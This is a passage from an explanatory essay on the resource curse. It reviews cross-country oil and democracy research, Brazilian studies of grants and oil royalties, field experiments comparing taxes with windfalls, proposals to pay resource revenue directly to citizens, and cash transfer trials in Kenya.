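Andersen and Ross also reran Haber and Menaldo's regressions, allowing the effect of oil to change around 1980. Oil had a clear negative effect on democracy in the later period, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the date they chose for the change. With the change set at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. With the change set at 1984, it lowered the score by 4.7 points. They estimate that oil income explains only about 4.5 percent of the variation in democracy scores within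 authoritarian oil producers after 1984.

They think nationalization caused the change but say they can't prove it. Something else could explain the difference between the two groups. For example, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell after the Soviet Union stopped protecting them, and most had little oil. Adding countries like these to the comparison group would widen the gap in the table even if oil had no effect. The table doesn't account for this, but the regressions partly do, because they include how democratic each country's region was becoming.

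### Arabia, Latin America and the role of institutions

The result also depends on a few countries. In Ross's original data, the effect of oil shrank by about 60 percent after controlling for whatever else the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula had in common, but it remained statistically significant.

Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, go further and argue that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the peninsula. They think that even there, the small states on the Gulf coast are misleading evidence because of survivorship bias. Without oil, a tiny sheikhdom might have become part of a larger neighbor instead of an independent country. Lists of countries therefore include small monarchies with oil but omit similar ones that lacked it. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this, they found no evidence of a curse.

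Elsewhere, the record since the early 1980s is mixed. Latin American oil producers became democratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy, then stalled or went backward. In Southeast Asia, some producers became democracies and others remained dictatorships. Mexico and Indonesia, two big producers with long-lived authoritarian governments, democratized around the end of the twentieth century.

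Oil may even have helped democracy in some places. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without it. He argues that oil money lets an elected government help the poor without taxing the rich as heavily, so the rich have less reason to support a coup. If he is right, low taxes, which are thought to weaken citizens in the Gulf, protect the right to vote in Latin America.

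Smith and Waldner attribute the regional differences to the institutions through which dictators ruled and the groups that supported them. Many economists also emphasize institutions. *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (Chirkova 2017), a review of research mainly on economic growth, reports that recent authors disagree about whether resources do harm on average, but almost all agree that they threaten countries with weak institutions. Under the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko, for example, income per person in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo fell by about 4 percent a year, despite the country's copper, cobalt and diamonds.

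This argument can easily become circular. If a government wastes its oil money, people will blame weak institutions, and cite the waste as part of the evidence that the institutions were weak. To avoid this, researchers have to rate a country's courts, parliament and civil service before the money arrives. Even then, whatever produced good courts, such as an educated population, may also be what protects the country later.

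Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, makes a narrower claim than the title of his 2001 article suggests. He finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. Andersen and Ross add that other studies found oil had no effect on the average democracy. On this evidence, oil does not make a country that already holds free elections especially likely to lose them.

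There are exceptions, such as Venezuela, which became a democracy in 1958 and gave refuge to people fleeing dictatorships elsewhere in the region. According to Chirkova, its income per person peaked in 1977, and its government gradually abandoned democratic values after Hugo Chávez came to power in the late 1990s. Oil probably helped pay for Venezuelan democracy when prices were high and made it vulnerable when they fell.

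A democracy score can also miss much of what accountability means, because it measures whether a country holds competitive elections but not whether voters use them to punish a mayor who steals.

### Brazil's population thresholds

Economists can study that directly in Brazil, where the federal government pays each municipality a grant that depends on its state and population. The grant rises in steps at set population thresholds, one of which is 10,189 residents. A town of 10,200 people is therefore entitled to more money than a town of 10,150 in the same state, though the two are unlikely to differ much otherwise.

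Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, used these thresholds to measure how extra money affects local politics. Their corruption data came from federal audits of the budgets of randomly chosen municipalities.

In practice, some towns received grants that did not match their official population. A mayor with good connections might have arranged this, and might also be more corrupt, so the researchers could not simply compare towns that got more with towns that got less. They used only the difference in money that the rule itself produced:

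effect of money = jump in corruption at the threshold ÷ jump in grants at the threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that towns just above a threshold receive grants 20 percent larger on average than towns just below it, and that the share of towns where auditors find corruption is 9.4 percentage points higher. Then a 10 percent increase in the grant raises that share by 4.7 points.

That was their estimate for a 10 percent larger grant, using a broad definition of corruption. Severe violations rose by 7.3 percentage points, or about 16 percent of their usual level. The share of the mayor's opponents with a college degree fell by 2.7 points. Even so, the mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points.

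Voters rewarding a more corrupt mayor may sound perverse, but Brollo and colleagues show how it could happen even if voters are rational. In their model, a mayor receives a budget τ, secretly keeps r and spends the rest on services:

g = θ(τ − r)

Here g is the value of the services and θ is the mayor's competence. Voters see the services but not the theft, and they don't know exactly how competent the mayor is.

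Suppose the budget is 100, voters expect the mayor to keep 10, and a mayor of average competence has θ = 1. If the mayor keeps 19, voters get services worth 81 instead of the 90 they expected. They conclude that the mayor is 10 percent less competent than average and may vote for someone else. If the budget is 200 and nothing else changes, voters get services worth 181 instead of 190, so the same theft makes the mayor look only about 5 percent less competent than average.

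A bigger budget therefore makes stealing safer. It also makes office more attractive to people who care about the money. In the model, these people are less able candidates, and an incumbent who faces weaker opponents can steal even more safely.

Two further results support this account. When audits exposed corruption, voters seem to have punished it less in towns just above a threshold. Extra money increased corruption more where the mayor's opponents had less education. But education is a rough measure of a candidate's quality, since it doesn't reliably predict honesty. The estimates also apply mainly to towns near the thresholds and may not hold for big cities or national governments.

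These grants can increase corruption and also improve schools. Brollo and colleagues mention work by Stephan Litschig, which found that larger grants in the 1980s increased spending on schools and improved literacy.

In the model, a larger budget makes the same theft harder to notice, even if local taxpayers fund the whole budget. This result does not depend on voters caring less about federal money than about their own taxes. The thresholds show what happens when officials get more outside money, but not whether they would have behaved better if the same amount had come from taxes.

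### Oil royalties and "missing money"

A second Brazilian study examines what residents got from oil royalties. Petrobras, the national oil company, pays close to 10 percent of the value of its output in royalties, and about 30 percent of those royalties go to municipalities. Officials extend each coastal municipality's borders out to sea, and part of the royalties from an offshore field goes to the municipalities whose extended borders cross it. In 2000, royalties supplied about 30 percent of revenue in the 25 municipalities with the most oil per person.

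Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had none. Each area was a municipality or a small group of municipalities. In 1970, before the offshore discoveries, the two groups looked similar once the researchers allowed for factors such as location and distance from the state capital. Mayors don't control where offshore oil lies, so later differences between the groups probably came from the oil.

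The oil money reached municipal budgets, and other levels of government did not cut their grants in response. Mayors reported spending much more on housing, education, health, transportation and payments to households, and they did not use the money to cut taxes.

Caselli and Michaels then checked these reports against surveys and administrative records of outcomes such as housing, roads, school and health facilities, and how much welfare people received. Some had improved slightly, some had worsened slightly, and others had not changed. Household income had barely risen. The gains were much smaller than the reported spending should have bought, and they called the difference "missing money".

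The population of the oil areas grew no faster than elsewhere, so newcomers had not used up the benefits. Caselli and Michaels suspect embezzlement and describe scandals involving mayors in several of the largest oil-producing municipalities. Chirkova reports that an earlier version of their study found that oil money was associated with larger homes for municipal employees but not for other residents.

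The evidence of theft is circumstantial. Some money may have gone to inflated contracts or useless projects, which hurt residents but are not always criminal. The study covered only 31 oil areas, so it could also have missed modest improvements. But if a town reports a large increase in school spending and its schools barely change, its residents have good reason to complain, whatever the cause.

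### What Norway can and can't show

All Brazilian towns operate under the same national laws and courts, so comparing them can't show whether better institutions would have protected the money. Norway is the usual example of a country whose institutions did protect its oil money. It introduced universal suffrage in 1913 and found its first big oil field in 1969, so oil can't have created its democracy or distorted it from the start. According to Chirkova, natural resources made up 62 percent of Norway's exports in 2010, yet it is among the most successful resource-rich countries.

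Norway's government, like the Gulf governments, keeps a large share of the country's oil rent. It taxes oil profits at 78 percent and owns much of the industry. Norway is still a democracy, which rules out the simplest version of the resource curse, that state control of oil rent is enough to destroy democracy.

Norway had several advantages at once, so its case doesn't show what protected it. It had long-established courts and parties when it found oil. It was also fairly rich, which in Ross's model is enough to make oil much less harmful. Norwegians kept paying high taxes, including a 25 percent tax on most purchases, so they never became the untaxed citizens that rentier theory describes. Most of the oil money goes into a savings fund, which limits how much politicians can spend in a year.

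Botswana offers limited evidence that a country can depend on minerals and still hold regular elections without being rich first. Its mineral exports, at 35 percent of GDP, put it at the top of Ross's list of countries that rely on non-fuel minerals. It was very poor at independence in 1966 but has held regular elections ever since. However, one party won all of them until 2024, and diamonds may have helped it stay in office.

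Norway's high democracy scores could also miss a smaller problem. If oil money led Norwegians to watch somewhat less closely how their government spent it, the country would still hold free elections and score nearly full marks. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how closely Norwegians and, for example, Swedes follow public spending, and two countries would be weak evidence that oil caused any difference.

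### Money for officials and money for citizens

In almost all of this research, the money goes to officials. The oil revenue in the country studies belongs to governments, and the Brazilian grants and royalties go into municipal budgets. Ross examined government spending, but his measure covers what governments buy and the salaries they pay, not cash payments to citizens. If a government gave all its oil money away in equal checks, his measure would count none of it as spending.

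The country studies could hardly have tested such payments. Ross's data end in 1997 and Haber and Menaldo's in 2006, before Iran and Mongolia began their payments. Neither study counts Alaska separately because it is not a country.

Some economists propose paying resource revenue directly to citizens before the government can spend it, a policy called direct distribution. The Brazilian findings offer some indirect support for this. In the model of Brollo and colleagues, extra money encourages theft because it enlarges the budget that the mayor controls. If the federal government sent the extra grant directly to residents, the mayor's budget would not grow and stealing would be no safer than before. Residents could also tell whether the money had arrived. Mayors in the royalty study reported paying more to households, but surveys could not fully confirm the increase. Such a discrepancy would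 be much harder to hide if every resident expected the same amount on the same day.

But other parts of the theory would still apply under direct distribution. Rulers who also funded their own budget from oil would still not need taxes, and citizens might still feel grateful or dependent.

A direct test would compare two sets of towns with the same windfall, one where officials spend it and one where residents receive it in cash. Brazil could provide something close to this, because Maricá, an oil-rich municipality near Rio de Janeiro, now uses some of its royalties to pay many of its residents a basic income. Researchers could compare its audits and elections with those of other oil towns, though evidence from one municipality would be no more conclusive than evidence from Norway alone. For a clear answer, the federal government could choose by lottery which towns just above a population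 threshold had to pass their extra money on to residents.

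## Experiments that compare tax money with windfalls

Rentier state theory relies on the claim that people watch their government more closely when its money comes from taxing them. Neither the comparisons between countries nor the Brazilian studies could test this directly, so political scientists have run experiments in Indonesia, Uganda, Ghana and Congo. Most of these experiments hold the amount of public money constant and change only its source.

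### Bargaining and loss

Scholars give two main reasons why taxes might make people more demanding. One is tax bargaining, the idea that a ruler who needs people's taxes has to offer them something in return. Suppose a ruler could collect 100 if people cooperated, but would keep only 50 after paying to force them. The ruler would gain from any concession that cost less than 50, such as a parliament or better roads. A ruler with 1,000 in oil money has much less reason to share power for an extra 50.

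The bargaining argument doesn't require taxpayers to feel strongly about their money. They have influence because they have something the ruler wants, and those whose wealth is easiest to move have the most. But Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, points out that bargaining can't explain why untaxed citizens don't use other kinds of power, such as their votes. She also describes a tax that involved no bargain. Until 2006, every adult man in Uganda had to pay a "graduated tax" or risk jail. Local observers believe people became less politically engaged after the government abolished it. The government did so because the tax had become a rallying point for the opposition, which suggests leaders may respond to angry taxpayers by taxing less rather than governing better.

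The other reason is loss aversion, people's tendency to care more about losing something than about gaining the same amount. Martin Sandbu suggested in 2006 that people see stolen taxes as a loss and stolen oil money as a gain they never received. Martin turns this into a model in which a citizen compares what they have with what they expected:

x = y(1 − t) + G − r

Here y is income before tax, t is the tax rate, G is the value of public services and r is the amount the citizen expects to have. Martin assumes that citizens expect to keep their whole income, so r equals y and x equals the value of services minus the tax.

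Suppose a government has 10 to spend on each person, and officials steal 4 of it. A citizen who paid no tax gains 6 in services instead of 10. A citizen who paid the 10 in tax gets 6 back and is 4 worse off. If losses count twice as much as gains, the theft creates a grievance of 4 for the untaxed citizen and 8 for the taxed one. If protesting seems worth the trouble only at a grievance of 5 or more, only the taxed citizen will protest.

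### A simulated tax in Indonesia

*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) tested the claim in Blora, a district of Java with oil and gas. Paler published the results as *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). In the three months before a 2010 local election, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages and paid them for about two hours of their time.

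Half of the participants earned 10,000 rupiah, or about $1, and kept it. The canvasser then set out another 10,000 to represent the district's revenue per person, explaining that 8,000 of it came from windfalls such as natural resources and central government transfers. The other half earned 14,000 rupiah. After they had planned how to spend it, the canvasser took 4,000 as a tax and added 6,000 from elsewhere to represent the same district revenue. Both groups therefore kept 10,000 rupiah and saw the same public budget.

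The tax made people somewhat more curious about how the district spent its money. In the tax group, 81 percent wanted to learn more, compared with 76 percent in the windfall group. The tax didn't make people more willing to contact officials or join a demonstration.

Participants could also send the district government a postcard saying either that they were satisfied or that it should do a better job. Sending it required a walk to a mailbox that took about ten minutes on average, and about 78 percent of each group did so. Paler subtracted the share who sent approval from the share who demanded improvement. Among people who had not heard how the district spent its money, the result was 77 points in the tax group and 71 in the windfall group. The tax had no significant effect among people who had heard, or in the sample as a whole. Since Paler measured several outcomes, the six-point gap might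 be due to chance.

The information about spending had a much greater effect. Participants had guessed that the district spent about 55 percent of its budget on services and programs for citizens, and canvassers told half of them that the real figure was about 30 percent. Among people who didn't get this information, 34 percent thought their leaders were doing worse than expected. Among those who did, the share was 77 percent in the windfall group and 79 percent in the tax group, so the source of the money made little difference to their dissatisfaction. The information also raised interest in monitoring the budget by 7 to 8 points, compared with 5 points for the tax. For a government funded by windfalls, publishing clear accounts may do more for accountability than introducing a small tax.

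Paler found little sign that people felt the tax as a loss. She offered them gambles, expecting people who had just lost 4,000 rupiah to take more risks to win it back, but the tax group was no more willing to gamble. But people in the tax group were about 4 points more likely to say that the district's money belonged to its citizens, and 5 points more likely to say the budget was relevant to their daily lives. Paler concluded that this sense of ownership was the more likely reason for their greater interest.

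Participants in the tax group paid a tax and were also told that taxes supplied 40 percent of the budget, so the experiment can't separate the effect of paying from the effect of being told. The tax also had limited room to strengthen the belief that the money belonged to citizens, because 77 percent of the windfall group already said it did. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, a record of attempts to check the study, reports that later researchers reproduced seven of the study's eight main claims from the original data.

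### Paying to punish a leader

Martin tested whether people would give up their own money to punish a leader. In 2012 she recruited 371 people in three low-income neighborhoods of Kampala, Uganda, and randomly assigned each to be a Citizen or a Leader.

In the tax version of her game, the Citizen earns 1,000 shillings, worth about 40 U.S. cents. The organizer takes 500 of it as a tax, doubles it and gives the resulting 1,000 to the Leader. In the grant version, the Citizen earns 500 and the Leader gets 1,000 from outside. In both versions, the Citizen now has 500 shillings and the Leader has 1,000. The Leader decides how much of the 1,000 to pass to the Citizen, who can then pay 100 shillings to make the Leader lose 400. Nobody receives that money, and the two play only once, so the Citizen gains only satisfaction from punishing.

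On average, Citizens in the grant version punished Leaders who passed on less than 408 shillings. In the tax version the threshold was 460 shillings, about 13 percent higher. The effect was largest among wage-earning men aged 20 or over, whose threshold was 362 shillings in the grant version and 470 in the tax version. Among 18- and 19-year-olds the effect was close to zero. Martin had expected this pattern, reasoning that people who have paid taxes in real life have more experience to draw on.

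The average increase was worth only about 2 U.S. cents. This increase shows that the source of the money can influence people even when they have nothing to gain, but it doesn't show how many would risk arrest at a protest. The Leaders shared about the same amount in both versions, so the extra demands didn't make them more generous. The Leaders were ordinary residents playing a role, and real politicians might respond differently.

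In 2013 Martin also tested whether people apply a general rule that leaders must be especially careful with taxes. In this version, with 649 people, an Observer who had paid no tax could punish the Leader for treating the Citizen badly. Observers demanded almost exactly the same from Leaders who had received taxes as from those who had received grants. Martin concluded that taxpayers punish more because they have suffered a loss themselves. But the Observer also had no claim to the money, so the result fits Paler's explanation about ownership equally well.

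The Observers' indifference is relevant to taxes that only a few people pay. If a government taxed only AI companies, most citizens would be in the Observers' position and might watch the money no more closely than they would watch oil revenue. But unlike the Observers, they would gain or lose from how the government spent it.

A survey that Martin ran in nine Ugandan districts found a larger difference. Each respondent saw pairs of imaginary officials accused of stealing public money and chose which one should face prosecution. They chose officials accused of stealing citizens' taxes 62 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for those accused of stealing foreign donors' money. However, respondents had to choose one of the two and didn't have to do anything further, so the survey doesn't show whether people who think stealing taxes is worse would act against either crime.

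### A personal share of oil and aid money

If ownership is what matters, governments or campaigners might be able to create it without a tax. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Owning It*, tested this in Kampala in 2017 by having 1,032 Citizens play versions of Martin's game. In some versions, the organizers told Citizens that half of the Leader's 1,000 shillings was the share of the oil or aid money "that belongs to you, as the citizen". The Citizens never held this share. The table shows how each version changed the smallest payment that Citizens would accept without punishing the Leader.

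| What happened to the Citizen | Compared with | Change, in shillings |
|---|---|---|
| Paid 500 in tax | A windfall and no tax | +42 |
| Heard that 500 of the oil money was theirs | Oil money with no personal share | +44 |
| Heard that 500 of the aid money was theirs | Aid money with no personal share | +40 |
| Heard that oil money belongs to all Ugandans | Oil money with no such statement | Almost none |

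Assigning people a share had about the same effect as taxing them, which counts against the idea that people must physically lose money before they will defend it. De la Cuesta and colleagues think that ownership comes first, because people can feel a loss only if they already regard the money as theirs. Citizens' ratings of how far they felt the money belonged to them statistically accounted for about half the effect of the tax and about half the effect of the aid statement. The link was weaker for oil, where the researchers asked a cruder question.

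Telling people that the oil money belonged to everyone had almost no effect, but telling them "500 shillings of this is yours" did have an effect. Governor Hammond's dividend in Alaska takes the second approach by turning a common fund into a specific amount for each person. A law declaring that AI wealth belongs to all humanity might therefore do little by itself to make people watch how a government spends it.

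De la Cuesta and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 2,514 people in 11 Ugandan districts. They told some participants how much oil or aid money the government had received over ten years and helped them work out what it could have bought for them. They report that a stronger sense of ownership led people to demand more of their leaders here too. But people may have reacted partly to learning how much money there was. The main analysis covers only heads of household, whom the researchers expected to respond most, so the effect on other adults may be smaller.

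Leaders could also take ownership away from citizens. President Yoweri Museveni has called Uganda's reserves "my oil". If people come to accept such claims, they may stop expecting anything from the revenue.

### Equal concern for taxes, oil and aid

Several of the same researchers got a different result when they asked people about real public money. In *Taxation without Representation?*, De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran identical experiments with large representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. Roughly half the participants were willing to sign petitions and donate money to have public spending scrutinized, but participants were no more willing when the money came from taxes than when it came from oil revenue or foreign aid.

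*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) offers two possible reasons. People in both countries may feel that all public money is theirs, including oil and aid revenue. They may also hardly notice the taxes they pay, because shops include value-added tax in their prices. In the laboratory, by contrast, an organizer takes coins away while the taxpayer watches.

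These results are consistent with the laboratory findings. Together they suggest that taxes make people more demanding when the tax is visible and people didn't already think of the money as theirs. If so, citizens might still watch what their government does with a large windfall, as Kuwaitis' anger about corruption in 2011 also suggests.

### A real tax campaign in Congo

The strongest evidence that taxation changes behavior comes from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the provincial government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighborhoods. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied the results in 356 neighborhoods. For most residents, the tax campaign was the first time the state had registered them or asked them to pay a formal tax.

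The share who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. Because elections had been postponed indefinitely, Weigel worked with the government to create other ways for citizens to take part, as he explained on a World Bank blog. Residents could attend town hall meetings or submit evaluations of the government's performance. Weigel found that participation was about 5 percentage points higher in taxed neighborhoods, an increase of 31 percent, which implies that it rose from roughly 16 percent to 21 percent.

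To participate, the average person gave up the equivalent of a day's household income in time and money, which makes these results more convincing than survey answers. Residents of taxed neighborhoods also came to think that the provincial government had more revenue, wasted less of it and had a greater responsibility to provide services. They seem to have participated because they expected more from the government, rather than because they had become more cynical about it.

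Only about one household in nine paid, so the tax may also have affected people who paid nothing. Residents learn from a collector's visit that the government knows where they live and intends to charge them. This gives them a reason to attend a meeting, especially as officials used the meetings to discuss taxation. Some may have come to object to the tax or ask how to avoid it, which is political participation but not necessarily close scrutiny of public spending.

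Weigel compared places that had the tax campaign with places that didn't. He did not compare tax revenue with an equal windfall, so his results can't show whether oil money would have made people less attentive. They also don't show that the government provided better services afterward. Paler, Martin and Weigel all studied the pressure that citizens put on government, which is only the first half of the link between taxes and good government. None of them followed people long enough to learn whether they lose interest once a tax becomes routine.

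### Paying out revenue and taxing some of it back

Some economists think resource-rich countries could gain the benefits of taxation by first paying the resource revenue to citizens. In *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse*, Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian (2003) proposed direct distribution for Nigeria, whose poor growth they blamed on waste and corruption in the use of oil money. They expected corruption to affect the payments too, but judged that the scheme would still be far better than leaving the money with officials.

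In *Oil to Cash* (2015), Moss, Lambert and Majerowicz developed the idea for several countries. Moss summarizes the plan in three steps: put the revenue in a transparent fund, pay everyone a regular dividend by a simple public formula, and collect part of it back in taxes. The last step distinguishes the plan from Alaska's dividend, on which residents pay no state income tax. In *Direct Redistribution, Taxation, and Accountability in Oil-Rich Economies*, Devarajan, Ehrhart and colleagues also recommend taxing the payments, because they expect citizens to scrutinize public spending more closely when it is funded by taxes, which would make it more efficient.

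Suppose a country has resource revenue of 100 per person. Under one plan, the government keeps 60 for public services and pays each citizen 40. Under the other, it pays each citizen 100 and then taxes 60 back. Either way, the citizen ends up with 40 and the government with 60. If taxing the payments changes how people behave, the reason must therefore be what they can see, what they have to agree to, or what they feel they have lost.

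Under the first plan, people see a payment of 40 and may never learn that the government kept 60, whereas under the second they know both amounts. But the government could achieve much of this more cheaply by sending everyone a statement that their share was 100 and that it had kept 60 for services. The experiments in *Owning It* suggest that such a statement might have about as much effect as the tax.

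The difference in consent is harder to reproduce with a letter. A government that keeps the 60 can spend it without asking anyone. If it has paid out the full 100, it needs a tax law to collect 60 back, and citizens have to comply. They could refuse to pay if officials stole the money, which would give them the bargaining power that oil revenue normally takes away. If the government wanted to raise its budget from 60 to 70, it could cut the payment from 40 to 30 under the first plan or raise the tax from 60 to 70 under the second. Households lose 10 in both cases, but politicians might find the tax increase harder to defend. In Alaska, legislators repeatedly accepted smaller dividends but failed to introduce an income tax.

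Whether people feel a tax as a loss probably depends on when it is collected. Participants in the Indonesian and Ugandan games had earned their money, and Paler had the Indonesian participants plan how to spend it before the canvasser collected the tax. If a government paid out 100 in the morning and took back 60 in the afternoon, many people would think of it as a payment of 40. If it paid monthly and sent a tax bill at the end of the year, the tax would feel more like a loss, but many households would already have spent the money.

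Direct distribution might also help a government that can't raise taxes because citizens don't trust it. Brookings describes a "credibility trap" in which the government needs taxes when oil income falls, but citizens won't pay because they expect officials to steal the money. Promising to be honest doesn't help, because the government would have a reason to break its promise as soon as people had paid. Devarajan and Do use a game-theoretic model in *Taxation, Accountability, and Cash Transfers* to argue that such a government may have to give citizens control of the resource income before taxes can replace it.

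### The cost of collecting the tax

Critics object that paying people and then taxing some of the money back is wasteful. Suppose delivering a payment costs 2 percent of its value and collecting a tax costs 5 percent of the bill. Paying each person 40 would cost 0.8, while paying each person 100 and collecting 60 would cost 5. The extra cost may be worthwhile if it prevents officials from stealing a tenth of the budget, but not if citizens behave the same way under both plans.

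Weak tax collection is a more serious problem. If a fifth of citizens didn't pay, the government would collect 48 per person instead of 60. To make up the difference, it would have to charge everyone else 75. Those who paid would then keep 25 of their 100, while evaders would keep all of it. If only 11.6 percent paid, as in Kananga's property tax campaign, the government would collect about 7 per person. Countries with corrupt or weak governments might benefit most from tax bargaining, but they are the least able to collect the tax.

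A government could avoid this by deducting the tax before it sent the payment. Each citizen would then receive 40, as if the government had kept the 60. People could not refuse to pay and might not notice the tax. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues) shows that countries that rely more on indirect taxes, such as those included in shop prices, tend to have less accountable governments. In laboratory games in Uganda, de la Cuesta and colleagues (2020) found that people felt little ownership of money raised by hidden taxes and were less willing to punish leaders who kept it. People might overlook a tax on AI services just as easily if companies included it in their prices.

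But a deducted tax can still be visible. The canvassers in Indonesia and the organizers in Kampala took the tax themselves, so nobody could refuse, but people still reacted because they saw the money being taken. A payment slip showing "your share 100, tax 60, paid 40" might preserve some of people's sense of ownership, though not their power to bargain. Researchers could test this by giving people identical payments of 40 with and without such a slip and comparing how many asked to see the public accounts.

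A corrupt government may not agree to direct payments, since a ruler who depends on oil money to reward supporters has little reason to give it up. ECDPM's *Direct cash transfers to avoid the resource curse* argues that a policy can make economic sense and still fail because of the politics surrounding oil and minerals. Gillies, who examined the political feasibility of direct distribution, thinks it could create a group of citizens who defend good management of the revenue, but warns against taking the benefits for granted. The most promising time to introduce payments may be before the revenue arrives and anyone gets used to spending it.

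### Tanzanians discuss their natural gas

After Tanzania discovered large reserves of natural gas, the government expected revenue of only about $15 to $75 per person, according to the Center for Global Development's *Tanzania Poll Results*. Some experts feared that if ordinary citizens had a say, they would demand to spend it all at once.

*Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a nationwide experiment. Some participants received information about the gas and discussed in small groups what to do with the revenue, while others received only the information. The experts' fear was partly justified, because people already wanted to spend the money quickly and the discussions strengthened this preference. But people who took part also became more supportive of independent oversight of the revenue, limits on government borrowing,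 and selling the gas abroad rather than using it to subsidize fuel at home.

Quick spending isn't necessarily irresponsible in a country where most people are very poor, since money may be worth more to them now than to their richer grandchildren. Participants, who neither paid a tax nor received a dividend, turned against policies like Iran's expensive fuel subsidies and Mongolia's borrowing against future mining income.

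The discussions seem to have been essential. *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2017) found that information alone had no significant effect and the changes didn't spread to neighbors who hadn't taken part. In Blora, by contrast, a canvasser's account of the budget changed people's opinions immediately. But learning that officials have spent less on you than you thought is simpler than deciding how a country should manage its gas for decades.

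Birdsall and colleagues also showed the citizens' answers to members of Tanzania's elite before asking them some of the same questions. On most major issues, the elite's answers tended to move toward public opinion. They gave up nothing by agreeing in a survey, and they might act differently when deciding how to spend real gas revenue.

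## Cash transfer trials: gratitude, obligation and votes

Cash transfer trials study people who receive money without having paid for it, whereas the taxation experiments measured what people demand from a government after paying into it. The best trials assign the money by lottery or a strict cutoff, which lets researchers look for perceived obligation, the sense of owing something to whoever provided the money.

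### Why households in Kenya refused free money

GiveDirectly is an American charity that gives unconditional cash to poor households, mostly in Africa. In Siaya County in western Kenya, where it began work in 2011, more than 95 percent of the households it approached accepted. After it began working in Homa Bay County in July 2015, about 45 percent of households there and in neighboring areas refused, according to GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* (2016), although the charity was offering roughly a year's salary.

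GiveDirectly concluded that most of these people didn't believe the offer. Some explained the offer with rumors about cults and devil worship. Other organizations in the area had also met resistance to their programs on HIV, water and education, so the cash may have been only part of the problem.

For *The gift of free money* (2022), Schmidt held fifteen long interviews around one market town in Homa Bay, asking recipients, people who had refused and former field officers what they thought of the $1,000 offer. Many people in the area called it "blood money" and feared the donors would later demand the life of a family member. Nobody had told them of any condition, so they assumed the donors were hiding one.

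One man gave a different reason, which was that his father and the leaders of his Seventh-day Adventist church had taught him not to take anything for free. A Kenyan woman, Mary Akoth, told PBS that with "money that you have not worked for, you cannot be comfortable taking it". Both seem to have applied the norm of reciprocity to themselves. Seeing neighbors take the money and come to no harm could calm the fear of a hidden catch, but it would not persuade someone who thinks people should earn what they get.

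GiveDirectly set no conditions, but people who accepted the money also looked for obligations. Field officers showed households a brochure with many possible uses, to make clear that they could choose freely. The people Schmidt interviewed remembered only its sensible suggestions, such as houses, cattle and shops. Several took the pictures as guidance and hoped the donors would give more if they spent the first payment well. In Siaya, some chiefs told recipients to buy iron roofing for the same reason, and one man gave up plans to start a business because his chief wanted him to build a house.

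A former GiveDirectly officer told Schmidt that one elected official had tried to take credit for the program locally and to steer its money to herself. When that failed, she spread rumors against it. She was facing an election and had little cash of her own to hand out to voters.

A rumor could also make the money easier to accept. Many people in Siaya believed that Barack Obama, whose father came from a village there, had arranged the payments with the Kenyan politician Raila Odinga. The money was supposedly compensation to their ethnic group, the Luo, for elections they thought others had stolen from Odinga. Schmidt argues that people who believed this saw the cash as a rightful share rather than a gift, and that the rumor helped the program win acceptance. The rumor was false, but it gave people an explanation of who was paying and why they deserved the money. Alaskans have a similar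 explanation in the idea that they own the fund. Siaya and Homa Bay may differ in other ways, so the rumor may not explain the whole gap in refusals.

GiveDirectly considered leaving Homa Bay but stayed, partly because a large research project there depended on it. It set up an outreach team, went on the radio, recruited local opinion leaders and shared testimonials from earlier recipients. Refusals fell from 80 to 20 percent within two months in parts of Nyando subcounty, but stayed at around 40 percent in Rachuonyo East subcounty. The charity tried several methods at once, so it is hard to tell which worked.

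### Three explanations for the same payment

The psychologist Catherine Thomas and her colleagues tested how much the payer's explanation matters. They gave 565 residents of Nairobi's informal settlements about two days' wages each, and randomly varied the name and stated goal of the organization behind the money. FinDev Gateway's *Beyond “The Poor”* (2024), an account by the research team, describes the three versions. A "Poverty Alleviation Organization" wanted to reduce hardship among the poor. An "Individual Empowerment Organization" wanted people to pursue personal goals and become more financially independent. A "Community Empowerment Organization" wanted people to support those they cared about and help their communities grow.

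People who heard the poverty message expected more stigma, felt less confident in their abilities and were less likely to take up an opportunity to build their business skills than people who heard the community message. All three differences were significant, and they came from the explanation alone because the sum was the same in each case.

One possible reason is that the community message gave people a way to reciprocate. It presented them as people who would help others, so accepting the money didn't make them mere dependents. If that is right, the message may have redirected their sense of obligation from the donor to their neighbors.

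Thomas and colleagues asked recipients to predict which message would best motivate people in their community to build skills. According to the abstract in the AEA RCT Registry, these predictions ranked the messages more accurately than participants' own ratings or small pilot experiments did. A further experiment in the United States found that potential donors offered similar amounts whichever message they read, so charities could apparently drop the language of neediness without losing donations. Yet 97 percent of the 30 largest cash transfer programs in Africa have mission statements that stress what recipients lack.

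All three messages presented the money as help from an organization, and none presented it as a dividend that already belonged to the recipients. Calling it a dividend might reduce stigma even further, since shareholders have no reason to feel ashamed, but it would also give people less encouragement to learn a trade or help a neighbor.

### Support for the government in Uruguay

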